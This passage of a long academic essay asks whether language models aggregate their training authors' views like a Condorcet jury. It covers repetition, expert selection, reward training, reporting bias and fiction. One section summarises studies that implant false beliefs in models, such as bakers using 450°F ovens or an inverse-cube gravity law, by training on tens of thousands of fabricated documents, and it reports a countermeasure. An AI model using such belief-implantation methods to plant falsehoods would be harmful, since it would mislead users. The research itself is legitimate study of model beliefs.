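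No term in this sum refers to a person. To count people, developers would have to divide each author's terms by the number of times that author wrote the context, so that ten identical posts by one person together counted as one. They would need a record of who wrote each passage, which the training procedure does not have.

The sum doesn't refer to questions either. "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's capital city is" are different contexts with separate counts, although a person would recognise the same question in both. The loss also has a term for every comma and every "the", and most of these tokens answer no question.

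The training loss terms for a true sentence and a false one have the same form. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models have no access to ground truth and will reproduce the errors in their data. But Hila also describes them as reliable transmitters of knowledge that people have already tested. If most of the relevant text is correct, a model can output true sentences even though nothing in its training tests whether they are true.

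### Silence, repetition and length

Anyone who wrote none of the passages has a weight of zero. Many people who know the capital of Australia have never stated it online, and their knowledge has no direct effect on the counts. As *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) observes, anyone can edit Wikipedia, but not everyone does. Developers can also reduce an author's weight to zero by their choice of sources. GPT-2's developers collected text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, which left out many people who had written something. *You Should Write More Online*, an essay on Branwen's website, compares not writing to "erasing yourself" from future language models.

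Among people who do write, those who repeat themselves get more weight. Suppose 70 of 100 people believe the true answer to a yes-or-no question and post it once each, while the other 30 believe the false answer and post it ten times each. If every post has the same words before the answer, that context occurs 370 times, followed by the true answer 70 times and the false answer 300 times. The true answer makes up only 19 percent of the continuations, even though most of the people believe it.

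Each person who is right has a weight of 1/370, or about 0.3 percent, and each person who is wrong has a weight of 2.7 percent. The true answer would win a vote by 70 to 30, but a model with the lowest possible loss gives it a probability of 0.19. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs the false answer about four times in five, and at a temperature near zero it does so almost every time.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of posts by each person in the mistaken group.

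| Posts by each of the 30 people in error | True posts | False posts | Truth's share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 10 | 70 | 300 | 19% |

Three posts from each person who is wrong are enough to reverse the outcome, because everyone else posts only once. If all 100 people posted ten times, the true answer would still make up 70 percent of posts, and if only those who were right posted ten times, it would make up 96 percent. If another 900 people knew the true answer but wrote nothing, 97 percent of people would know it, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

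In this example, a contributor picked at random is probably right, but the false answer has more than four times as many endorsements. The assumption that models favour frequently endorsed statements therefore conflicts with the assumption that training represents "the average human contributor" to the data. When Nguyen and colleagues used models as aggregators of opinion, they treated the first assumption as a simpler way of stating the second.

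A larger corpus does not remove the problem. If we multiply the number of people on each side of the example by a million, the true answer still has 19 percent of the posts. DuVall's master's thesis in philosophy, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), argues that a model's output is likely to agree with the consensus of a given field because its training data is vast. That conclusion requires evidence that the consensus view also dominates the relevant text.

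Copying can have the same effect as repetition. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched a version of the Pile, an open corpus of 334 billion tokens, that still contained duplicates. One 64-token passage from a standard software licence occurs about 45,000 times in it. Whoever drafted that wording has a large influence on how a model continues it, but the programmers who pasted it into their files were not giving independent opinions. Developers can remove exact duplicates before training, but this does not remove the repeats when one person makes the same claim ten times in different words.

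Repeating an answer is different from writing at length. A 10,000-word essay on Australian cities might name the capital only once, as a ten-word post might. The essay contributes about a thousand times as many terms to the total loss, so it may do far more to shape how the model writes about cities. But if the two authors name the capital in the same context, they have equal weight there. Tokens, the unit Branwen uses, therefore measure an author's share of the whole training process reasonably well, but are a poor measure of the author's influence on a particular question.

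Even an essay that states its answer ten times may have less effect than ten separate posts that each state it once. A model can predict the essay's later statements by copying the earlier ones from the context, which does little to prepare it to answer the question when the essay isn't there.

The number of occurrences also affects how much training a topic receives. Thrampoulidis's version of the loss weights each context by how often it occurs. This weighting would not change the predictions of a model that could fit every context perfectly, but real models have limited capacity and training time. A small improvement in a context that occurs a million times lowers the total loss more than a large improvement in one that occurs ten times. A celebrity's marriages may therefore receive more training than the correct dose of a rarely used drug.

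Merrill and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The models had lower loss when completing sequences that appeared more often in the corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect with OLMo, whose corpus is open to inspection. Models' popularity judgments tracked exposure in the corpus more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, and the effect was strongest in larger models. These judgments concern prominence rather than truth, but they suggest that the amount of text on a subject affects a model's output even when that amount differs from an outside measure of public interest.

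### Contexts that occur only once

The derivation works best for contexts that recur. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which different people might complete with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". He thinks it very unlikely that every context in a real corpus has only one continuation. That is reasonable for short contexts, but a model's context can be thousands of tokens long, and most contexts that long probably occur only once.

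Merrill and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date and searched the Pile for their token sequences. Only 5 percent of two-token sequences were missing, compared with 98 percent of ten-token sequences and practically all 100-token sequences. On average, the longest sequence ending at a given position that also occurred in the Pile was less than five tokens long. Since long passages of new text so rarely match anything in a corpus this large, most long passages within the corpus are unlikely to match each other, apart from copies.

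In a context that occurs once, the formula gives its only author a weight of 1, and the best prediction is whatever that author wrote next. For a new question with no exact match in the corpus, *N*(*c*) is zero and the formula gives no answer. A model can respond only by generalising from passages that resemble the question, as the chess models had to do once a game had left familiar positions. Most of what models write also has no exact match in their training data. When the largest Pythia model sampled text at its default setting, 93 percent of its ten-token sequences were absent from the Pile, and at a temperature of zero, 69 percent were.

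A model may fail to match the frequencies even where contexts recur. As a check on his experiments with mathematics problems, Krestnikov trained models on solutions that followed no false rule, and compared the probability they gave the correct solution with the probability they gave 18 wrong ones. A model that matched the corpus would have given all of this probability to the correct solution. His 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7 percent, but his smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave it 64 percent and the rest to solutions that appeared nowhere in the corpus.

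*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives further evidence against literal counting. It compares one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories. The models often agreed, with "Sahara" making up 99 percent of the answers in its category and "oak" 95 percent. But the most common answer was also the one with the highest general word frequency in only 14 categories. If the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the most common answer would have had an average share of 12 percent, but its actual average was 63 percent. These results rule out a crude echo of word counts but not the influence of counts within a context, because a general frequency list includes every use of a word, such as "rose" as a verb.

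Generalisation makes author weights hard to calculate, but it does not make them equal. Suppose the 370 posts in the example all use different wording, and the model treats different wordings of the same answer as equivalent. It still trains on 70 true answers and 300 false ones. To recover the vote of 70 to 30, it would have to recognise that ten similar posts came from one person and count them as one. The loss does not reward this, though it does reward inferring what kind of person wrote a passage.

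### Predicting a kind of author

An author's weight depends on the context, so a change of wording can change whose text the model follows. Suppose that 270 of the 300 false posts open with "Do your own research", but only 7 of the 70 true posts do. Then 7 of the 277 posts with this opening give the true answer, or 2.5 percent, compared with 63 of the 93 other posts, or 68 percent. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 19 percent everywhere would have a higher loss than one that took the opening into account.

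With the same corpus and the same question, the model's most probable answer is therefore false after one opening and true after another. The share of people who are right is 70 percent, and the 68 percent comes close to it only because the opening words happen to separate out most of the repeated posts. If the people who are wrong had written in the same style as everyone else, the opening words would not have separated out their posts, and the true answer would have stayed at 19 percent.

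Chess provides some evidence that models can pick up information about authors. Zhang and colleagues found that their chess model's internal representations captured the players' identities. For language models, Krestnikov cites Joshi and colleagues, who connect models' truthfulness with "personas" in the corpus, meaning kinds of author who tend to write truthfully or not. He also cites Li and colleagues' finding that models faced with conflicting knowledge go by formality and surface quality. A formal style could help a model identify careful authors, but people can also write falsehoods formally.

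This dependence on context can make answers more accurate. A question that uses organic chemistry terms resembles chemists' writing more than most of the corpus, so the model may give chemists most of the weight. That would support DuVall's expectation that models match expert consensus better than the size of the corpus does. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that if some experts are more likely than others to supply a given input, a model that weights them accordingly might outperform the best expert even without a low temperature.

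But when a model follows chemists on a chemistry question, its answer is not the verdict of the millions of people who wrote its corpus. If a jury theorem applied here, it would apply to the much smaller group whose writing resembles the context. Rephrasing the question can change who is in that group, while adding a million authors who write only about football would add almost no votes to it.

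## The view that accuracy comes from something other than voting

If a model follows chemists on a chemistry question, it doesn't matter how many of its other authors misunderstand chemistry, so Condorcet's theorem may be the wrong test. A model can be right even if most of its authors are wrong, because the relevant text came from someone who knew the answer, or because people checked its answers during post-training and rewarded the correct ones. Most of the researchers whose findings support this view were studying how a program that imitates people, or learns from their writing, can answer questions that most of those people could not, and were not writing about Condorcet.

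### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu and colleagues compare a language model to a group of people, which can outperform each of its members in three ways. The members can vote, so that their mistakes cancel. They can pass a question about cryptography to a cryptographer and one about law to a lawyer. Or the cryptographer and the lawyer can work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which neither could do alone. Abreu and colleagues call the corresponding mechanisms in a model skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, respectively.

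Selection, unlike denoising, can work when authors write about different topics, as long as each test question is covered by at least one author. Generalisation doesn't require any author to have covered the test questions.

To study these mechanisms separately, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. For example, a character called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss. The researchers copied the world's structure from a real database but invented all the names, so no model could have seen the facts before. Each simulated author had its own version of the world, in which some facts were correct and others had the wrong entity, such as the wrong country. The researchers then trained a model on paragraphs these authors wrote about the entities and asked it to complete sentences about the true facts.

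In the denoising experiment, any author could be wrong about any fact, and errors were random. With 100 authors who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model completed over 80 percent of the sentences correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single author. This is a plurality vote, in which about 20 authors agree on the right answer while the other 80 scatter their votes over many wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, in which case a vote may not help.

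### Selecting the author who knows

Selection in who writes about a subject can make a model accurate even when most people are wrong. Suppose that one of a hundred people is a lawyer who understands a point of law and has written fifty passages about it. The other ninety-nine share a misconception, but only twenty of them have ever mentioned the subject, once each. The right answer then appears in 50 of the 70 passages, and a model at low temperature gives it almost every time, though that answer would lose a vote by 99 to 1. Unequal author weights can also overturn a correct majority when people who are wrong repeat themselves.

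Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this in the case of two authors, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) be the probability that author *a* answers question *x* correctly, and *w*ₐ(*x*) that author's weight on it. The model can outperform both authors at a temperature of 1 only if

the average over test questions of [*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)] × [*w*ₐ(*x*) − *w*_b(*x*)] is greater than 0.

Roughly, the author who is more likely to be right about a question must also tend to have more weight on it. Suppose half the questions are legal and half medical. A lawyer is right about 90 percent of the legal questions and 30 percent of the medical ones, and the figures are reversed for a doctor, so each scores 60 percent overall. If the lawyer wrote 80 percent of the legal text and the doctor wrote 80 percent of the medical text, the model is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 on each subject.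 With equal weights it would score 60 percent, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that a model sampling from an equal average never beats the best expert.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one author is right 90 percent of the time on every subject and the other 50 percent, giving the better author 80 percent of the weight satisfies it, but the model is then right 82 percent of the time, less often than the better author alone.

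For the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each author knowledge of different clusters. Authors knew 1 percent of the facts in some runs and 10 percent in others. The researchers also varied how closely authors kept to their own subjects. At the strictest setting, an author who was wrong about everything in a cluster never wrote about it, while at the loosest, such an author still included one in five of the facts that came up. With enough authors, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it improved as authors kept more closely to what they knew.

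This result may also owe something to voting. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but they describe creating the authors' errors much as before, by substituting another entity of the same type. If each author's substitutions were random, the wrong answers would still have scattered. A stricter test would give all the ignorant authors the same wrong answer.

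### Combining what different authors knew

Suppose one author knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. If they voted on it, the right answer would get no votes except by luck, but a model that has learned both facts could combine them to answer correctly.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, with a billion parameters. Each author knew a single cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The training text also included up to 80,000 combined facts, each joining two facts that the same author knew. The test used combinations that no author could have made. The model did better the more combined facts it had trained on, and it answered 34 percent correctly with all 80,000. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would score 20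 percent.

Adding reworded versions of the paragraphs raised the score from 34 to 37 percent, while rewording the combined facts made no difference. By far the largest improvement came when the model wrote down the intermediate step, in this case Galadron Abyss, before answering. It then got more than 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns generalisation into selection, because some author knew the answer to each step.

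They also suggest why a model might combine facts instead of memorising each combination. If three facts lead to a place and four lead away from it, those seven facts yield twelve combinations. With enough combinations in the training data, learning the separate facts and a rule for joining them takes less storage. But a model trained on 80,000 combinations, more than the 54,500 separate facts in this world, still answered only 34 percent correctly without the intermediate step. Either the joining rule takes a lot of storage to learn, or training doesn't reliably find the most compact solution.

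### Rewarding correct answers

Next-token training never tests whether an answer is true, but post-training can. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and an automatic procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. This deliberately moves the model away from the distribution of text in its corpus, as Cosma Shalizi (2025) notes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Raters resemble a jury more than the corpus's authors do, since they judge particular answers to particular questions, but they can reward a true answer for its truth only when they recognise that it is true.

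Developers can also reward answers that match a known correct one. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested this on short factual questions that models had to answer immediately. For each training question, a model produced several answers, and a second model marked each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. Training then made the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. To make sure models weren't just memorising new facts, Yang and colleagues removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

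The table shows the percentage of test questions that three models answered correctly before and after this training. All three had already had some post-training, so the differences show what this stage added, not how the models compare with a base model.

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64 → 70 | 55 → 66 | 49 → 60 |
| Natural Questions | 30 → 46 | 23 → 37 | 21 → 34 |
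| PopQA | 24 → 31 | 21 → 27 | 17 → 22 |
| SimpleQA | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |

Most of the gains seem to come from facts that the models had already learned but seldom produced. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item from the original models. Some questions that a model had answered wrongly at a temperature of zero had the right answer in only 9 to 16 of the samples. After training, the model answered about half of these correctly. But taking the most common of 32 answers from an original model helped only slightly.

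So rewards can promote an answer that would have lost a vote among the model's own outputs. This does not prove that most authors were wrong, because a model may learn a well-known fact badly. It also does not rule out a weighted vote. If post-training gives more weight to reliable kinds of passage, as Evans suggested, that could explain why rewards for some questions improved answers to others. Yang and colleagues did not trace answers back to passages, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

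The gain also depends on the accuracy of the check. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose only from 30 to 32 percent, because many correct answers that were worded differently received no reward. The training also made no real difference on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions that the models rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reward.

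### Writing out reasoning first

Writing out reasoning can help a model answer factual questions, such as who was the tenth king of Nepal, though the reason is less obvious than it is for long calculations. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off, so the corpus and training were the same in both cases. On 1,000 difficult questions, 90 percent of which needed only a single fact, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 20.6 percent of the time without reasoning and 27.9 percent with it. On an easier set, its score rose from 45.7 to 56.9 percent.

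Some of this improvement did not depend on what the model wrote. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model still scored 26.2 and 55.4 percent. They think the extra text lets the model do more computation before it answers.

The content of the reasoning can also help. The model named the wrong king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list, except the one that revealed the answer, and the model was right again. Meaningless text of similar length did not have this effect. In terms of author weights, the list of kings creates a new context, which may resemble passages from better sources than the question alone does.

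But a model can also generate false statements that lead it to a wrong answer. On the difficult set, answers were right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They estimated that keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. To find those attempts, they had the same model check each fact using web search, so this gain again depends on an outside check.

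Developers may not yet have trained models to reason well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to "think step-by-step" improved its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not help with mathematics, perhaps because training on problems with checkable answers had already taught the model to reason well about them.

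### A summary of what people have written

The jury argument treats a model's answer as a verdict, whereas *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, libraries, markets and elections, as tools that let people use information others have accumulated. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, though it may leave out the harm done by carbon emissions. A model is likewise a useful but incomplete summary of a huge body of text.

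Their list also includes election results, but not every summary on it is a vote. Nobody thinks a price is correct because most traders voted for it, for example. According to Shalizi, a model's output is a sample from the distribution of text that would follow the prompt, smoothed so that similar contexts are treated alike. He compares models to library card catalogues, which help readers find other people's work.

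Farrell and colleagues describe someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter as being in an indirect relationship with thousands of earlier applicants. Those applicants never judged whether this was a good letter for this job, so it makes little sense to call the letter their verdict. If we read a factual answer the same way, it is evidence of what people have written, and its truth depends on how well they knew the subject and who checked their work.

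Farrell and colleagues also write that models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample text. That describes a base model better than one trained on rewards for correct answers. But they stress that current models rely on human raters as well as their corpora, so their account allows for accuracy that comes from checking.

*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's shared language reflects what their society has learned by perceiving and acting in the world, and that a language model recovers an approximation of this "collective world model". On this hypothesis, training is more like pooling observations than counting opinions. But Taniguchi and colleagues call the resulting knowledge "pseudo-objective" because it combines many subjective views. A society can share a mistaken view, so we can't infer from the hypothesis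 how likely a particular answer is to be true.

### Trusting a model's record

A defender of the jury argument can object that these mechanisms explain accuracy only where somebody already knows the answer or can check it. Selection requires knowledgeable people to write enough about their subjects, rewards require a reliable judge, and generalisation requires true facts to combine. If nobody knows whether a new economic policy will work, there is no expert to select or known answer to reward. Condorcet's theorem seems to offer more, because a large group of independent voters who are each right 51 percent of the time can be reliable without any experts.

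One reply is that we can trust a model without knowing why it is accurate, because we can measure how often it is right. Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the kind we want to ask. Its accuracy on such questions is then very likely between 88 and 92 percent, whether its authors were independent or all copied from one encyclopedia. The jury argument also needs a measurement, since we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters' competence is above one half. Testing the model is usually easier than testing millions of authors.

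However, the measurement applies only to questions like those in the test. Before the extra training, Llama answered 64 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5 percent of those in SimpleQA, so neither figure is its accuracy on facts in general. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to improve it in common ones, and that the model may give no sign when a situation is rare. If a model is right about 98 percent of common questions and 40 percent of rare ones, and one question in twenty is rare, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. Someone who relies on that figure when asking a rare question will greatly overestimate the chance of a correct answer.

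Testing also requires correct answers, so it cannot directly show how reliable a model is on questions that nobody can answer yet. Forecasts can eventually be checked, so we can judge a model by its past forecasts, provided it made them before anyone knew the outcome.

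## Whether a text is a judgment on a definite question

A good record on test questions can show that a model is reliable, but not that the people who wrote its training text voted. They voted only if something in the corpus counts as their votes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal version of Condorcet's theorem, a vote is a variable with two possible values, such as "convict" and "acquit", and a voter is right when the vote matches the facts. A juror votes by answering the court's question, but nobody asked most of the corpus's writers a question. To treat their writing as votes, we have to work out which question, if any, each passage answers and what answer it gives.

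### Writing a sentence without believing it

The table shows seven invented passages about Australia's capital. The last column gives the word that follows "the capital of Australia is", which next-token training would count if those five words were the only context.

| Kind of text | Passage | Author's answer | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Canberra | Canberra |
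| Quotation of a view the author rejects | My uncle insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but he's wrong. | Not Sydney | Sydney |
| Fiction | It is 2190, and the capital of Australia is Sydney. | None | Sydney |
| Irony | Sure, and the capital of Australia is Sydney. Did you sleep through school? | Not Sydney | Sydney |
| Advertising | For food lovers, the capital of Australia is Sydney. Book now! | None | Sydney |
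| Question | Is it true that the capital of Australia is Sydney? | None | Sydney |
| Presupposition | When did Canberra become Australia's capital? | Canberra | (phrase absent) |

"Sydney" follows the phrase five times out of six, though none of the seven authors claims that Sydney is the capital. The author of the last passage assumes that the capital is Canberra, but that passage adds nothing to the count. The advertiser has a reason to praise Sydney whether or not the praise is true.

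These examples exaggerate the problem, because a real model uses much more than five words of context. It can learn that "Sydney" is likely after "My uncle insists that" and "Canberra" is likely after the opening of an encyclopedia entry. The fictional and ironic passages do harm only if what the model learns from them carries over to contexts where someone wants a straight answer.

Statements from fiction are hard to classify even when researchers know their source. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts statements about fictional cities, drugs and words in a third class, neither true nor false, because a model may recognise them from its training data even though they describe nothing real.

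Text that gives no judgment on a question can still improve a model. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. One version was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and fiction, with 2 billion words for each. The version trained partly on fiction was consistently better at predicting about two dozen words in Wikipedia passages, including "you" and "could", though the novelists had given no opinion on the subjects of those passages.

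### What people leave unsaid

Sincere assertions are also a skewed sample of what people believe, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the resulting gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. The phrase "was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Mentions of plane crashes outnumbered mentions of motorcycle crashes by more than two to one, although American motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled.

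Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave some facts out of what they write. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so they leave out what their listeners already know or can infer. People also prefer to write about what interests them. For example, we mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, the usual color.

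The people who wrote "murdered" weren't judging that murder is more common than breathing, so the counts aren't their votes on that question. Gordon and Van Durme also report on Knext, a program that collects general claims from text. It found almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. Judges evaluated 480 of its claims and rated those found more than once as more acceptable than those found only once, but further repetition made little difference.

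However, writers can reveal common knowledge without stating it. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and someone who writes that they dropped a glass but it didn't break suggests that dropped glasses usually break. A language model trains on such sentences, so it may learn facts that hardly anyone states. When it does, it infers the answer from remarks about other things rather than counting the people who gave that answer.

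Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured how reporting bias affects models that learn from images and their captions. People rarely mention what is absent from a photograph or which object is to the left of another. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION-2B, a very large web collection, described spatial relations, and another 0.1 percent used negation to describe the image.

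They then asked models to choose the one true caption from four, each stating that an object did not have some attribute. Five models trained on LAION scored between 11 and 14 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Larger models and more training data barely helped. Some commercial models did better, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 65 percent. Their developers have not published the training data, so we can't tell whether those models were trained on more examples of negation.

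A further experiment shows that the caption writers left out things they knew. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard caption collection, two captions used negation and two described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these things, giving the writers a definite question to answer, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

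Richer captions probably help models too. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model further on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, its score on a counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7 percent. This evidence is about images, and a text model may be better at inferring what people leave unsaid. Still, it shows that when a statement is missing from a corpus, we can infer little about how many people would agree with it.

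### Training on claims that nobody believes

If training counted authors' judgments, a claim that no author believed should gain little support from being repeated. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model trains on invented documents that present a false claim as fact. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents in styles such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained.

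The model then used the false temperature when it wrote recipes or software for an oven. For most of the 24 claims, it also kept defending the falsehood through four rounds of argument with another model. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. After training on documents that described gravity as following an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text.

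Slocum and colleagues got similar results whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. This counts against the idea that training automatically gives more weight to credible authors. However, replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, and the paper cites earlier work in which models learned to favour sources that had proved reliable.

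These documents at least looked like sincere assertions. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, used documents that were openly labelled as false, following an experiment by Mayne and colleagues. In one set of about 10,000 documents, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a warning that the events had not happened. Penman trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on four such sets and then asked it questions that did not include the warning.

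The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model identified the claims as fictional. The last column is for a different training method, which Penman calls Goggles, applied to documents without warnings.

| Set of documents | Ordinary training, no warnings | Ordinary training, with warnings | Goggles, no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| Dentist | 30 | 0 | 76 |
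| Novelists | 1 | 1 | 89 |
| Mixed | 7 | 12 | 94 |

The warnings had no consistent effect, though they should have turned thousands of votes for a claim into votes against it if each document were a vote. The largest difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected, but the 30 percent figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way. With warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time on average.

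The model fails even though it can understand a warning. When a document and its warning are both in the context, models readily treat the claims as untrue. Penman suggests that a warning may have little influence in training because it is short compared with the document. The form of the loss may be another reason, because a model has to learn the story to predict the details of Sheeran's training programme, whether or not a warning comes first.

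Goggles are small networks that change how training adjusts a model's weights. Penman trained them to make the model answer more like it does when told in its context that the documents are fiction. Their success shows that a model can learn a claim as fiction, but ordinary training on a document with a warning rarely achieves this.

The kind of warning may matter. In an informal LessWrong post, the user gabeorosan reports that a flat statement that a document was false had little effect on models. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, significantly reduced how far the models accepted its claims. The user suggests this is because both resemble the ways ordinary text marks something as untrue.

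We should therefore be careful about applying Penman's results to novels. He used thousands of documents that imitated forum threads and magazine articles and all supported the same claim. Real fiction is easier to recognise. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) found that, in most comparisons, simple classifiers separated fiction from other writing almost perfectly, using clues such as verbs of perception and nouns for body parts. A corpus also contains reviews and encyclopedia articles that describe Sherlock Holmes as a character, so a model has better evidence about him than about Sheeran's medal.

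Learning what happens in a story is also different from believing it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on invented documents made models better at predicting answers to questions about those documents, while training on ordinary web text did not. A person who read the documents would improve in the same way without having to believe them. A model that believed the story, rather than just learning it, would present it as fact when nobody had mentioned it.

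Training can partly tie a claim to a context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that each followed a prompt stating the false claim. With that prompt, the model held to the claim more firmly than a model without this training given the same kind of prompt, but it was easier to argue out of the claim than models trained with Slocum and colleagues' method. A similar link to context might keep the contents of novels apart from the rest of a model's knowledge, but this experiment doesn't test that.

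### Questions with more than two answers

Even when authors do answer a question, it often has more than two possible answers. List and Goodin proved a version of the jury theorem for this case. Suppose each voter independently chooses option 1 with probability *p*₁, option 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on. If the right option has a higher probability than each wrong option, it is more likely than any other to get the most votes, and the probability that it does approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

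As with two options, each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a voter picks it. The correct option can therefore win even if voters are wrong more often than right. If they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, any competence above 1/*k* is enough, where *k* is the number of options.

Suppose each voter has a 40 percent chance of choosing the right answer and a 15 percent chance of choosing each of four wrong ones. Most votes are wrong, but among 101 voters the right answer leads each rival by an average of about 25 votes and wins more than 99 percent of the time. The right answer needs far more voters to win reliably when its expected lead is narrow. List and Goodin calculated that with 1,001 voters and three options with probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 percent, the right one wins outright only 49 percent of the time. With probabilities of 40, 35 and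 25 percent, it wins 96.5 percent of the time.

The theorem requires people to be more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one, which depends on whether their mistakes are spread across the wrong answers or concentrated on one. If that condition holds, a vote among more than two options can still be reliable.

### One answer in several wordings

List and Goodin's theorem is about votes for answers, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. Suppose people write down which country has produced the most Nobel laureates. As before, 40 percent give the right answer, and 15 percent each name Germany, France, Sweden and Japan. But those who are right split evenly among "United States", "USA" and "America", so each of these strings gets only 13.3 percent, less than any of the four wrong answers.

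By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the probability that a wrong string gets the most votes approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, even though the right answer has more than twice the support of any other answer.

Lowering the temperature also makes it worse. Suppose a model's probabilities match these shares, and a program picks whole answers. At a temperature of 1, the program gives the right answer 40 percent of the time. This falls to 37 percent at 0.5 and 19 percent at 0.1, and the right answer almost never appears near zero. Low temperature removed mistakes in the chess experiment because the good move was usually the most common one, but here no single wording of the right answer is the most common.

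Researchers call this problem surface form competition, because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. A program picks one token at a time, so the result can depend on spelling. If "United States of America" replaced "USA" in the example, two of the three right wordings would begin with "United". That token would have a probability of 26.7 percent, higher than that of any wrong answer.

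Dividing an answer's support among its wordings can also favour the truth, since a popular mistake may have more wordings than the correct answer. But even if every author wrote exactly one sincere answer, the most probable string would not reliably express the answer with the most support.

Several methods can repair this:

- If we know all the likely wordings, we can add up their probabilities. In the example this restores the lead of 40 percent to 15.
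- We can also sample many answers from the model and group those that mean the same. Out of 100 samples, about 40 would name the United States. Someone, or another model, has to decide which answers are equivalent, and this can be difficult when one answer is vaguer than another.
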